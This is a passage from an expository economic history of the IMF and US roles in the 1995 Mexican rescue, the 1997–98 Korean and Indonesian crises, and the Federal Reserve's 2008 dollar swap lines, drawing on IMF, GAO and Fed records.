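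Clinton said he had "worked with other countries to prepare a new package", and Rubin told reporters that Summers had got the IMF to increase its share. The IMF's history, which Boughton based on internal documents and interviews with the participants, concludes instead that Camdessus thought of the larger loan himself and consulted no one in the administration beforehand. The IMF, which published the history, has an obvious interest in showing that its head did not take orders from Washington. Still, the sequence of calls supports Boughton's account, since Summers had told Fischer at one in the morning that nothing more could be done, and Rubin wrote in his own memoir that the figure surprised him.

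But Camdessus had little independence that morning. The Treasury had chosen to announce a package that both sides thought too small, at an hour that left the Fund no time to consult its members. Camdessus also told Rubin the figure two hours before he told his own directors.

### The vote and the five abstentions

Directors normally have three weeks to study the papers for a loan. The revised paper on Mexico reached them at midday on Wednesday 1 February, and Camdessus moved the meeting from the afternoon to the evening so that they could consult their capitals. Summers feared that an open split would unsettle the markets, so the G7 deputies held a long conference call while the Board met, but they did not agree either.

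When the meeting ended at 11:30 p.m., seven European directors, with about 32 per cent of the votes, appeared to oppose the loan. Five of them, from Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway, asked the Fund to record them as abstaining. The Belgian director made the same request but withdrew it on instructions from Belgium's finance minister. The French government had its representative state its concerns without formally objecting.

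The Europeans objected that the loan was too large and could endanger the Fund's own money, and that a rescue would encourage private investors to take bigger risks next time (moral hazard). They also believed that Camdessus and the Americans had arranged the deal between themselves. The German government separately faulted Summers for dropping the guarantee plan without consulting it, which left the IMF to fill the gap.

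The abstentions had no effect, because a loan needs only a majority of the votes cast. During the meeting, some participants wondered whether this loan might need 70 per cent of the total voting power, since it also required a change to the Fund's currency budget. That rule did not apply, but if it had, seven directors with 32 per cent could have blocked the loan.

On 4 February the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, including those of Germany and Britain, unanimously endorsed the loan. Boughton takes this as a sign that the protest was mainly about procedure. That seems only partly right, because the Europeans had argued against exceptional access since 12 January, when they still had time to discuss it, and they tried again in June to hold back some of the money. They also objected to the procedure. At the monthly meeting of Group of Ten central bank governors in Basel on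 11 February, several of the Europeans attacked Camdessus for overstepping his role, and he was not welcome there for some months afterwards.

### How much of the money existed

The IMF and the US administration advertised a package of about $50 billion. The table's figures for amounts drawn come from the IMF and the GAO.

| Source | Announced | Drawn in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (ESF, with Federal Reserve swaps inside the limit) | $20 billion | $13.5 billion by 22 December (GAO) |
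| IMF | $17.8 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Central banks through the BIS | $10 billion | nothing |
| Bank of Canada | about $1.2 billion | $237 million by September |
| World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank | about $1 billion | $2.75 billion approved in June |

Mexico could not have used the $10 billion from the BIS. The central banks required liquid collateral for the full amount, so to borrow a dollar Mexico had to set aside a dollar it already owned. Officials at the Fund fully understood this only on 16 February, when the *Financial Times* published a long report on the rescue. The collateral requirement also ruined Camdessus's appeal to other central banks. He had written to 32 of them asking for loans on terms comparable to the BIS's, and by mid-February none had replied positively.

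The Fund would therefore have to provide nearly all of the second $10 billion, if the money came at all. Camdessus thought that Mexico needed to show a large sum for a short time, and he still hoped to raise short-term money elsewhere. Rubin thought that Mexico needed loans for several years and that the IMF had already promised them. On 21 February, hours before he was to sign the American loan agreement, he told Camdessus that he would cancel it unless the Fund went ahead with the full $17.8 billion. He then said publicly that he expected the Fund to provide the money. Camdessus took the question back to the Board with options that included withdrawing the extra $10 billion, but the directors left the original decision in place.

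The decisions about payments are better evidence of American pressure than the events of 31 January. In June, Summers and Camdessus agreed over lunch how much the United States and the Fund would each pay out that summer, so that neither would carry much more of the risk. In a joint memorandum, European directors asked the Fund to leave its later payments unspecified, but the other directors refused because they feared alarming investors.

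The IMF's rules at the time let a member borrow up to 100 per cent of its quota in a year and 300 per cent in total, except in exceptional circumstances. Mexico's arrangement came to 688 per cent over eighteen months, or 459 per cent a year, which would exceed even the Fund's higher limits today. The largest previous commitment to any country had been $5.8 billion, to India in 1981. Mexico still owed the Fund $3.8 billion from an earlier programme, and by the end of 1995 its total debt to the Fund was more than six times its quota.

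### What the United States asked in return

The two governments signed four agreements on 21 February. Mexico could use the $20 billion as renewable swaps of up to 90 days, swaps of up to five years, and American guarantees of up to ten years on bonds it sold to private investors. The Federal Reserve provided up to $6 billion of the short-term swaps, and the Treasury promised to repay the Fed if Mexico did not.

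The short swaps carried the US Treasury bill rate, about 5.5 per cent in August 1995. The longer ones cost more, 10.16 per cent for money paid out in April and May, because the Treasury added a risk premium that rose with the amount Mexico owed. Mexico also had to add to the pesos it had handed over, each quarter, if the currency fell. The guarantees would also have been expensive, with a fee of about $1.9 billion on $8 billion of bonds in GAO's example, and Mexico had not used them by the end of the year. The IMF charged about 5 per cent plus small fees and took no security.

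The Treasury took Mexico's oil export revenue as security. Foreign customers of Pemex, the state oil company, had to pay through a bank in New York, which passed the money to a Mexican account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The money went on to Mexico's central bank as long as Mexico kept up its payments, but the United States could keep it if Mexico defaulted. About $6.8 billion passed through the account in 1995, but only $25 million to $30 million on an average business day, so the balance at any one time could not have covered a serious default. The Treasury thought the arrangement gave a high degree of assurance of repayment. GAO disagreed, though it accepted that the oil account and the policy conditions together made repayment more likely. Some IMF officials worried that in another crisis the United States would reach Mexico's export earnings before the IMF did.

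Mexico also had to keep to its IMF programme and its own announced policies. Before each drawing it had to tell the Treasury how it would use the money, and the Treasury could refuse. The programme became harsher on 9 March, when Ortiz raised value-added tax from 10 to 15 per cent and cut public spending by 1.6 per cent of national output.

Mexico finished repaying the United States in January 1997, ahead of schedule, because the loans were expensive and it wanted its oil revenue out of the account. The Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan, put the American profit at $500 million. Mexico paid off its IMF debt in August 2000, also early.

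### Whether the loan was legal

The law allowed the Treasury Secretary to lend abroad from the Exchange Stabilization Fund only if the loans were consistent with American obligations in the IMF on orderly exchange arrangements. The Treasury's lawyer gave a favourable opinion on 21 February, the day of the signing and three weeks after the announcement, and the Justice Department gave another on 2 March. Loans of more than six months also required a statement of emergency to Congress, which Clinton sent on 9 March.

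GAO examined two main questions. The first was whether the Exchange Stabilization Fund could make such long loans. It had never lent for five years or guaranteed a debt for ten, and its longest swap with Mexico since 1982 had run for up to a year. GAO found that the law set no limit on their length once the President had declared an emergency. The second was whether helping a government repay its bondholders counts as stabilising exchange rates. The law leaves that judgement to the Treasury Secretary, and Rubin had decided that it did because the crisis had destabilised the peso and affected the wider exchange-rate system. GAO said it had "no basis to disagree" with the Treasury's and the Justice Department's lawyers.

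GAO works for Congress and had no reason to favour the Treasury, so its view carries weight. But it answered a narrow question, because almost any reasoned decision will pass legal review when a statute makes an official the final judge of his own compliance.

Schwartz objected to the statute itself, arguing that the fund it created breaches the separation of powers. She thought Congress had rubber-stamped the law in 1934 along with most of the New Deal, and would be unlikely to pass it today. She doubted that a court would ever rule on the question, because ordinary citizens have no standing to sue. The Mexican loan strengthened her objection, because the President lent $20 billion within hours of learning that the House would refuse him $40 billion in guarantees.

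However, the House never voted, and its leaders knew about the loan, since Clinton met them that Tuesday morning to ask for their support. Congress could also have amended the statute afterwards. On the evidence, the loan was lawful under the statute, whether or not a court would have upheld the statute itself.

### Contagion or a bailout

Some contagion occurred. Share prices in Buenos Aires and São Paulo fell by about 6 per cent on 21 December. Argentina and Brazil withdrew a $1 billion pledge towards the rescue when capital began to leave their own markets. According to GAO figures, six emerging economies, including China and Indonesia, together sold about $1.7 billion of shares abroad in the last quarter of 1994 and none in the first quarter of 1995.

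It is much harder to say what would have happened without the loans. Fischer wrote in February that Argentina, Brazil, Hungary and Turkey would have been in extreme difficulty. The Fund's researchers had calculated that the effects on growth in the United States and most of Latin America would be modest, but their estimates relied on past relationships and could not capture a panic. Argentina eventually took Schoenberg's route and agreed to raise taxes, and the Fund extended its loan in April. Brazil managed without IMF money. In a speech that May, *Drawing Lessons from the Mexican Crisis*, Camdessus (1995) himself credited Argentina's quick reaction with helping to contain the danger.

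Announcing the loans did not stop the panic in Mexico. The peso fell from 6.35 to the dollar on 30 January to a low of 8.1 in early March, and Rubin considered abandoning the agreement. The recovery began with Ortiz's tax increases and spending cuts, after which the peso rose 18 per cent in a day. The loans did not work on their own, but they probably made the new programme believable, since Mexico would otherwise have run out of dollars before the cuts could take effect.

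Critics were wrong that American taxpayers would pay for the bailout, but largely right that it let tesobono holders escape a loss they deserved, having already earned high returns for the risk. Outstanding tesobonos fell from $29.2 billion to $700 million by the end of November 1995, and Mexico borrowed about $28 billion from official lenders that year. Much of the early capital flight came from Mexican residents, probably led by people who had heard about the trouble at the meeting on 19 December.

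Mexicans who held no tesobonos bore the losses. Output in the third quarter of 1995 was 9.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, unemployment peaked at 8 per cent, and interest rates on short-term peso debt reached 83 per cent in March.

Officials had considered repaying less than the full value of the tesobonos but decided this would damage Mexico's ability to borrow later. They also saw no orderly way to negotiate with so many separate creditors, which was a real difficulty at the time. The Fund did not systematically study afterwards how private lenders might share the cost of a rescue, and had no strategy for it until the Korean crisis of 1997. Much of the strength of the moral hazard argument comes from this omission, because investors could reasonably expect the same treatment in the next crisis.

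The United States had reasons for acting that the Europeans did not share. Mexico bought about $40 billion of American exports a year, which supported some 700,000 jobs, and the Treasury estimated that a financial collapse could raise illegal immigration from Mexico by up to 30 per cent a year. The Americans may have been right about contagion, but they had a strong motive to lend even if they were wrong.

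### New rules in Washington and at the Fund

In April 1995, Congress responded to the loan with the Mexican Debt Disclosure Act, which it attached to an emergency defence spending bill. The act required the administration to hand over a wide range of documents about the rescue, some of them classified, before Mexico could receive more money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Disclosure was the only condition, and payments to Mexico continued in the spring and in July.

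The Fund's changes had more to do with speed. At a Board retreat on 26 January, Camdessus had complained about having to wait while the staff report went by telex or fax to capitals. He said the Fund was facing the first financial crisis of the twenty-first century with the techniques of the nineteenth. In his May speech he also asked for stricter rules on the data members give the Fund and for quotas to be roughly doubled.

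In June the G7 leaders, meeting in Halifax, Nova Scotia, asked the IMF to create an Emergency Financing Mechanism. They wanted strict policy conditions, large upfront payments and a faster procedure for exceptional loans. The IMF's Board adopted the mechanism in September. It was a policy statement on how the IMF would respond to another emergency, modelled on its response to Mexico, and it created no new fund or type of loan.

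The mechanism addressed the Fund's slowness, which was the reason Camdessus gave for acting as he did. It could not require a treasury to consult other shareholders before announcing a package, so it left the Germans' complaint unresolved. The Fund expected to use the mechanism rarely, but used it repeatedly in the Asian crisis of 1997–98 and even more often in 2008 and 2009.

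## Korea and Indonesia, 1997 to 1998

When currencies collapsed across East Asia in 1997, the IMF's Executive Board approved loans to Indonesia and Korea under the Fund's new Emergency Financing Mechanism. But the leading shareholders had already settled much of what the Board approved, in direct talks with the Fund's management and the borrowing governments. The United States had also just helped stop a Japanese plan for a separate Asian fund.

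### The Asian Monetary Fund

Thailand's currency, the baht, collapsed in July 1997. The first offers of aid fell short, so Japan called a meeting in Tokyo to raise more. Nine Asian and Pacific governments pledged money (Amyx 2005, *What Motivates Regional Financial Cooperation in East Asia Today?*). American officials attended but pledged nothing, two years after Congress had fought the Treasury over the loan to Mexico. Korea and Indonesia were among the lenders, and by December both were borrowing from the IMF.

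Eisuke Sakakibara, Japan's vice minister of finance for international affairs, wanted a permanent version of the Thai arrangement. In September, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund that would not include the United States, and governments discussed it at the IMF's annual meeting in Hong Kong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asian Nations Plan to Set Up Money Fund* (1997), the fund would have had up to $100 billion, nearly six times the $17.2 billion package for Thailand.

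The American government feared that the new fund would lend on easier terms than the IMF and so weaken the IMF's hold over borrowers. It also worried about a Japanese-led regional body in which it had no seat. The IMF opposed the plan too, and Business Standard reported that both the IMF and the American government considered a second fund unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that Japanese officials had replied that the fund would lend only together with the IMF.

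That assurance is hard to reconcile with the political scientist Yong Wook Lee's argument that Japan left the United States out on purpose. In his account, Japan's finance ministry wanted to defend Asia's state-led model of development against the American-led rescue of Thailand. If he is right, Washington had good reason to expect softer conditions.

Summers "effectively blocked the move", according to GlobalCapital's *Point counterpoint*, a 2009 article for which Sakakibara gave an interview. Japan had not won over its own region either. Hughes, in a study of Japan's part in the crisis, lists China and the Europeans among the opponents. Amyx explains China's position. Japan first approached China through Hong Kong's monetary authority, only months after Britain had handed the territory back, which probably offended Beijing. China was also negotiating to join the World Trade Organization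 and had to consider how supporting the fund would look to the Americans. Chinese officials asked Japan to wait for their decision, but Sakakibara went ahead anyway. Japan never specified how the fund would work. American opposition was probably enough to kill the plan, but without China the fund would have been weak anyway.

In place of Japan's proposed Asian Monetary Fund, crisis countries negotiated with the IMF one at a time, while Japan also lent to its neighbours. On an American initiative, governments formed the Manila Framework Group within the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum to monitor economies and give early warning of crises. Unlike the proposed fund, this group included the United States.

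### Korea's first programme

Korea's economy looked healthy before the crisis, with growth of about 7 per cent a year, low inflation and little government debt. But its banks had borrowed foreign currency for short periods and lent for long periods to heavily indebted conglomerates. According to *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises* (2003), a review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, an IMF team visited in October 1997 and concluded that Korea would avoid serious harm if it dealt promptly with the problems in its financial sector.

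Within weeks foreign banks were refusing to renew their loans. Korean officials quietly approached the American and Japanese governments and the IMF for emergency money, and Camdessus flew to Seoul in secret on 16 November. Korea made a formal request on 21 November, only days after a new finance minister had denied that it would. The Fund's staff found that Korea had only about $7 billion in usable reserves. The published figure included dollars that the central bank had placed with Korean banks' overseas branches and could not quickly get back.

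The Board approved a loan of $21 billion on 4 December, thirteen days after the request. Mexico had waited 26 days for its loan in 1995. Korea's loan was a record 1,939 per cent of its quota, partly because the quota was small for an economy of Korea's size. Two weeks later the Board created a new type of lending, the Supplemental Reserve Facility, and the Fund paid out later instalments of the loan through it.

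In return Korea raised interest rates, planned a small budget surplus and closed nine merchant banks. It also promised changes to trade policy, company law and the labour market. The evaluators judged the financial reforms necessary. The other changes may have helped the economy in the long run, but Korea recovered before it had carried them out.

The United States influenced these terms through several channels. The IMF's major shareholders dealt directly with its management over the main elements of the programme, and with the Korean government. Some of their officials stayed visibly close to the IMF's negotiating teams during the Asian crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found the shareholders' involvement proper given the sums at stake, but thought these contacts exposed staff to political pressure and made borrowers suspicious of the IMF's motives.

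It is harder to show that the US Treasury wrote any particular condition. The evaluators had no automatic right to see management's exchanges with national governments, and the records they used do not cover those exchanges. Suspicion has often fallen on the opening of Korea's markets. In its letter of 24 December, the Korean government promised to lift all limits on foreigners' access to its bond markets from 1 January. That suited foreign investors, but Korea also badly needed their dollars, so the promise alone is weak evidence of who asked for it.

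### The second line of defence

The Indonesian and Korean packages combined IMF loans with money from other lenders. The evaluators give these figures, with Brazil's loan of the following year for comparison:

| Borrower | IMF loan | Share of quota | World Bank and regional banks | Governments and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, November 1997 | $10.1 billion | 490% | $8 billion | $18 billion |
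| Korea, December 1997 | $21 billion | 1,939% | $14.2 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Brazil, December 1998 | $18.3 billion | 600% | $9 billion | $14.5 billion |

For Korea, the last column included $20 billion that a group of governments, among them the United States, offered as a "second line of defence" in case the rest was not enough. IMF staff first counted on this money to cover what Korea would need. Late in the process they were told not to rely on it, and they covered the shortfall on paper by raising their estimate of how many short-term loans foreign banks would renew.

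For example, suppose, using invented figures, that Korea has $80 billion of short-term loans falling due and $20 billion to meet them. If the banks renew half of the loans, Korea must repay $40 billion and is $20 billion short. If staff instead assume that the banks will renew three quarters, Korea's projected repayments fall to $20 billion and the projected shortfall falls to zero, even though no one has lent Korea any more money.

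The evaluators called the assumed renewal rate unrealistic and the programme "clearly underfinanced", which was not openly stated in the papers given to the directors. So the directors voted on a programme whose most important figure did not reflect what the staff had originally expected. This matters more than how quickly the Board met. The new procedure sped up the vote but could not ensure that the papers were candid.

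The governments may have thought they would never have to pay, since nobody draws on a promise large enough to calm investors. According to Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations*, senior US Treasury officials privately told bankers they had fully expected the agreement and the promised $57 billion to restore lenders' confidence.

The won fell by 39 per cent in the two weeks after the IMF Board approved Korea's programme. Days after the vote, Korean newspapers published leaked IMF documents showing the true state of the reserves and the short-term debt. Investors also doubted that the money in the second line of defence would be available. Korea never drew on it, and Indonesia never drew on its own bilateral pledges.

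### The Christmas rollover

Korea's remaining problem was a run by foreign banks. If it had $7 billion in usable reserves and owed ten banks $2 billion each in the same week, the first three banks to ask would get their money, the fourth would get half, and the other six would get nothing. Each bank would therefore want to ask first, even though all ten would probably be repaid if they waited. Each would wait only if it believed the others would too.

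The IMF had warned its major shareholder governments that, without enough official money, somebody might have to persuade the banks to renew their loans. The governments refused at first because they did not want to pressure private lenders and feared that doing so would drive capital out of other emerging markets. Once the first programme had visibly failed, they called their banks and urged them to announce together that they would keep their credit lines to Korea open.

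On 24 December the banks' agreement became public, together with faster IMF payments and a stricter reform programme. Kim Dae-jung, who had won Korea's presidential election six days earlier, firmly backed the programme. The IMF's role in the rollover was to track daily how much the banks were still lending and to pass this information between governments. In early 1998 the banks agreed to exchange their short-term loans for Korean government debt maturing in one to three years. In its letter to Camdessus of 7 February, which the IMF published, Korea called the extension "voluntary".

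The won recovered from 1,965 to the dollar on 24 December to about 1,400 by the end of March. Korea's output still fell by 6.7 per cent in 1998, before growing by 10.9 per cent in 1999. Foreign banks fared better than Korean taxpayers, because the government now guaranteed debts that Korean banks had taken on.

The rollover is the best argument for letting a few rich governments run a rescue. The Executive Board had no authority over banks in New York, Frankfurt or Tokyo, but the American, German and Japanese governments could summon the banks' chairmen. The evaluators thought that close American involvement in the early negotiations probably made it easier for the United States to take the lead later. But the same governments had rejected a rollover before the first programme, and Korea lost reserves for the next twenty days. The evaluators allow that the banks might not have agreed until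 the first attempt had failed. That is possible, but by then Korea had almost run out of dollars, and nobody could have been sure that the banks would agree in time.

### Who wrote Indonesia's conditions

Pressure on the Indonesian rupiah began in July 1997. Reform-minded economists in the government hoped an IMF programme would help them close failing banks and open up protected industries. President Suharto, who had ruled since the 1960s, seemed to want the Fund's advice but not its money. As the rupiah kept falling, Indonesia asked for a full loan, which the Board approved on 5 November.

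The first programme already contained structural conditions, which both the Fund's staff and the Indonesian reformers wanted. They covered export taxes, domestic monopolies and government procurement, and Indonesia had to close sixteen banks before the Board would vote. Suharto's family publicly attacked the closures. One of his sons moved his closed bank's assets into another bank he had bought and continued banking. The government revived a power project involving one of Suharto's daughters. The central bank lent freely to weak banks, and by the end of November it had created 45 per cent more base money than the programme allowed for the end of December.

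More people wanted to influence the second programme. Directors on the Executive Board, reflecting opinion in some major shareholder governments, pressed the staff for far more structural reform, with precise steps and dates. World Bank staff in Jakarta felt that the IMF had left them out in November, and they helped draft the new conditions. Fischer joined the negotiations himself, and senior officials from shareholder governments were also in Jakarta. They believed that investors would return only if Suharto's government broke openly with its past practices.

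On 15 January 1998 Suharto signed the new letter of intent while Camdessus looked on, and a photograph of the signing became a symbol of national humiliation. The letter contained a long timetable of reforms, but new plans for the banks and for companies that could not pay their foreign debts came only at the end of the month. The rupiah kept falling. The Fund never brought this programme to the Board, so the directors never voted on the conditions that some of them had pushed for.

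Economists disagree about the strategy. Martin Feldstein argued that the structural conditions intruded on decisions that belonged to the borrower and distracted everyone from the crisis. Summers held that confidence could not return until the underlying causes had gone. Indonesia partly supports Summers's view, because favours to the President's family had wrecked the November programme. But the reforms depended on the same President. Suharto reportedly spoke of a "guerrilla war" against the IMF and considered a currency board, which would have fixed the rupiah to the dollar and tied the money supply to the reserves. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the long list of conditions drew attention away from the banks and may have damaged confidence when it became clear that Suharto did not intend to carry them out.

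Leaders and senior officials from Germany, Japan and the United States visited repeatedly in March and early April to support the IMF's programme, and Indonesia dropped its plan for a currency board. Interest rates finally rose under a new agreement in April. In early May the government raised fuel prices faster than the IMF had advised, riots followed, and Suharto resigned on 21 May. In June a dollar cost 15,250 rupiah, up from about 2,400 a year earlier. Output fell 13 per cent in 1998. Foreign conditions cannot explain a collapse on that scale, because Indonesia carried out few of them.

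### Stone's study of six crises

*IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance* (Stone, 2008) examines whether this way of deciding was typical. The Independent Evaluation Office gave Stone access to classified IMF records, and he interviewed current and former officials about six crises: Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. The terms of his access allowed the office to publish only a summary, which is the best general account of how these rescues worked, though outsiders cannot check it against the files. For Indonesia, Korea and Brazil, Stone used the material behind the 2003 evaluation, so the two studies are not independent.

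Stone found that the normal limit of 300 per cent of quota did not constrain lending in urgent crises. The borrower asked for a sum it thought politically feasible, and the leading shareholders settled the figure, usually in a conference call of the G7 deputies. The United States was central every time. Stone sometimes had difficulty reconstructing how the shareholders had arrived at the figure, even with the classified files. Loans already had political approval when they reached the Board, but directors still argued most about their size and were most likely to abstain over it, as five Europeans had over Mexico.

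The Board did not write the conditions either. Management avoided bringing a programme to the directors before it had secured a comfortable majority, which in practice meant G7 support. The G7 deputies' interference in the conditions peaked during the Asian crisis, and the United States was dominant in setting the structural conditions for Indonesia and Korea.

A shareholder government that lobbied the Fund on a borrower's behalf could only make enforcement more lenient, because payments stop by default when a borrower misses its targets. Stone's earlier statistical work on 26 post-communist countries is consistent with this. Countries that received a lot of American aid faced much shorter suspensions and went off track more often, while aid from other rich countries had no such effect. He argues that lax enforcement helped cause the crises in Russia and Argentina.

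Secrecy made all of this hard to correct. Management did not trust the Board with confidential information, staff had to defend management's line to the directors, and nobody outside could later establish who had decided what. Stone says this also hurt the Fund, which could not point its critics to a clear record. In 2002 the IMF adopted a framework for exceptional access to bring its formal rules closer to its practice. Stone doubts that new procedures will achieve much and recommends opening the old files.

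He found that in most of the six cases, US preferences did not differ much from those of the other G7 countries or from the strategy that the Fund itself preferred. When they all agree, an outsider cannot tell whether the United States imposed a decision or merely led the meeting, so the cases in which they disagreed are the most informative about American control.

In Brazil in 1998, informal agreement among powerful states overrode a technical judgement that turned out to be right. The IMF's staff thought that the real, Brazil's currency, was overvalued and pressed for a faster depreciation. Brazil's government refused, and some major shareholders took its side because they feared the effect on world markets soon after Russia's default. Stone identifies the United States as the dominant backer of Brazil's position. Many of the Fund's directors doubted that the exchange rate could hold,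 and some complained that the Board had not properly discussed the alternatives. The Board approved the IMF loan in early December, and Brazil let the real float in mid-January 1999. Its economy grew by 0.8 per cent that year, whereas the Fund's revised programme had forecast a fall of 3.8 per cent.

### Reserves and the Chiang Mai Initiative

Korea and Indonesia reacted differently to the experience. Korea repaid the IMF ahead of schedule and built up a large stock of dollars. The evaluators' tables give official reserves at the end of each year, in billions of dollars:

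| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 20.4 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 96.1 | 102.8 |
| Indonesia | 16.6 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 27.2 |

Korea added $82 billion to its foreign reserves in four years, nearly four times the IMF's loan. Fear of another rescue was probably not the only motive. After the crisis, Korea's exports exceeded its imports by so much that its current account surpluses totaled $85 billion over the same period, and the central bank's dollar purchases also kept the won from rising. Even so, a government with $100 billion in reserves has much less need of a conference call among the G7 deputies. Malaysia had avoided the IMF by restricting outflows of short-term capital, and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung notes that Malaysia recovered at least as quickly as the countries that borrowed.

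The collective response came in May 2000 in Chiang Mai, Thailand, where the finance ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, China, Japan and Korea agreed to build a network of swap lines between pairs of countries. By early 2005 they had signed 16 agreements worth $36.5 billion, according to Amyx. China had opposed the Asian Monetary Fund but supported this plan. Amyx attributes the change mainly to Beijing's diplomatic effort to reassure neighbours that had come to see China's growth as a threat.

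The network depended on the IMF, which its members had wanted to avoid. A borrower without an IMF programme could draw only 10 per cent of the money, for 90 days, renewable once. Across all 16 agreements, that 10 per cent came to $3.65 billion, less than a fifth of Korea's undrawn second line. The region had no body to judge a borrower's policies, and Japan and China, which expected only to lend, carried the risk of default. The arrangement was close to what Japan had promised Washington in 1997, a regional fund that worked alongside the IMF.

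GlobalCapital reported that by 2009 the members were planning a common pool of $120 billion. When Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it obtained them through a swap line from the Federal Reserve.

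## The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines, 2008 to 2020

On 28 October 2008 the Federal Reserve's policy committee, the FOMC, agreed to lend up to $30 billion each to the central banks of Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and Korea had all borrowed from the IMF in the 1990s, on conditions that required major changes to their budgets and interest rates. But the 2008 decision was made by ten American central bankers in one afternoon, and they asked for no policy changes in return. At least seven other countries wanted the same help and did not get it.

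### Why foreign banks ran short of dollars

During the boom, many European banks bought American mortgage securities and other dollar assets. They paid for these largely with short-term dollar loans from other banks and investment funds, and took out new loans as the old ones fell due. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018) describe in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* how this funding tightened in the summer of 2007. All three had been officials at the Federal Reserve or the Treasury, and Sheets had proposed the most disputed of the lines, so they were partly judging their own work.

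Suppose a German bank holds $10 billion of American mortgage bonds and finances them with 30-day dollar loans. If its lenders refuse to renew, it has a month to find $10 billion. It can sell the bonds in a falling market, or trade euros for dollars while other banks are trying to do the same. The European Central Bank (ECB) can lend it any amount of euros but cannot create dollars.

Because of the shortage, the Fed was also losing control of the overnight rate between banks, which it holds near a target to steer the American economy. European banks tried to borrow dollars as soon as New York opened, which pushed the rate up. It fell in the afternoon, after the European working day ended. Foreign banks were also selling mortgages and other assets to raise cash, which added to the pressure on American markets.

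In December 2007, Fed staff proposed lending dollars to the ECB, which would pass them on to European banks. Some people at the Fed thought foreign central banks should use their own dollar reserves, which countries hold for such emergencies. They also feared the loans would make foreign central banks careless or alarm investors. The FOMC still approved $20 billion for the ECB on 6 December and, within days, $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. The ECB presented itself as merely helping the Fed with an American problem.

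The euro area's reserves would not have covered its need for dollars. Its central banks together held roughly $200 billion in foreign currency, and the ECB eventually borrowed more than $310 billion from the Fed.

### From two partners to fourteen

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the Fed added seven partners in the next nine days. On 29 September it raised the limits for all nine. The table gives them in billions of dollars:

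| Central bank | Joined | Limit before 29 September 2008 | Limit from 29 September, or on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | December 2007 | 120 | 240 |
| Switzerland | December 2007 | 30 | 60 |
| Japan | 18 September 2008 | 60 | 120 |
| United Kingdom | 18 September 2008 | 40 | 80 |
| Canada | 18 September 2008 | 10 | 30 |
| Australia | 24 September 2008 | 10 | 30 |
| Sweden | 24 September 2008 | 10 | 30 |
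| Denmark | 24 September 2008 | 5 | 15 |
| Norway | 24 September 2008 | 5 | 15 |
| New Zealand | 28 October 2008 | none | 15 |
| Brazil, Korea, Mexico, Singapore | late October 2008 | none | 30 each |

The increase of 29 September took the total from $290 billion to $620 billion, about two and a half times what the IMF could lend to all its members. According to the transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008*, the FOMC met by telephone at nine that morning and the Fed planned to announce the result at ten. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations in New York, said the foreign central banks had asked for more "with some encouragement on our part". The Bank of Japan had not yet confirmed. Banks were charging each other over two percentage points above the expected overnight rate for three-month dollar loans, and almost all lending had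 shrunk to overnight loans.

The FOMC had already authorised a small group of its members, the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, to enlarge the lines. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, asked the full committee to approve the increase anyway because the sums were so large. All ten voting members voted in favour.

The Fed can create any number of dollars, but at first it could not lend them freely without losing control of interest rates. New dollars end up in commercial banks' accounts at the Fed, and banks with more than they need lend the surplus overnight, which pushes the overnight rate below the Fed's target. For a year the Fed offset its lending by selling government securities. After Lehman failed, the Treasury borrowed extra cash and left it at the Fed, but Congress limits federal debt, so the Treasury could not do this indefinitely.

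In early October 2008, Congress passed the bank rescue law, which also let the Fed immediately start paying interest on banks' balances. Banks then had less reason to lend surplus dollars at low interest rates, so the Fed could supply more dollars without pushing short-term rates below its target. Within two weeks it removed the size limits on its swap lines with the ECB, the Bank of England, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Japan. Congress never voted on the swap lines, but the law had removed the main practical limit on their size.

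Foreign central banks owed the Fed $62 billion in mid-September 2008, $500 billion by the end of October and more than $580 billion at the peak in mid-December. At that peak, the ECB owed more than $310 billion, the Bank of Japan more than $125 billion, the Bank of England $50 billion and the Swiss National Bank $16 billion. The borrowers repaid most of it in the first half of 2009, because the loans usually cost a percentage point more than the expected overnight rate, which was unattractive once private lenders returned. The Fed closed the lines on 1 February 2010 without a loss.

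### The proposal for Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore

Guillermo Ortiz, who had negotiated Mexico's 1995 rescue as finance minister, was governor of the Bank of Mexico by 2008. He approached Fed officials in October, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Several large Mexican companies had bet against a rise in the dollar and were losing heavily. Ortiz said that Mexico would use its own reserves to deal with this, but that a swap line from the Fed would reassure investors.

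*Drawing the line*, a political scientist's study of how the Fed chose its swap partners, reports that Korea had asked for a line earlier and that the Fed turned it down throughout September 2008 (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019). The Fed feared that a line for Korea would bring many more requests from emerging economies.

Sheets, then director of the Fed's international finance division, argued for four swap lines before the FOMC on the afternoon of 28 October. The debate takes up about 35 pages of the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*. Each central bank could draw up to $30 billion until 30 April 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008). The Foreign Currency Subcommittee could approve individual drawings of up to $5 billion.

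The $30 billion limit matched those for Canada, Sweden and Australia, but the Fed set stricter terms for the new borrowers. They would have to announce each drawing and how they had distributed the dollars. If one defaulted, the Fed could seize that borrower's other assets at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Sheets gave three reasons for choosing Brazil, Mexico, Korea and Singapore. They mattered to the world economy, since the first three each had a GDP of around $1 trillion and Singapore was a major financial centre. Their governments had followed prudent policies, so their troubles seemed to come mainly from the rich countries. He also thought the lines would help, if only by calming investors.

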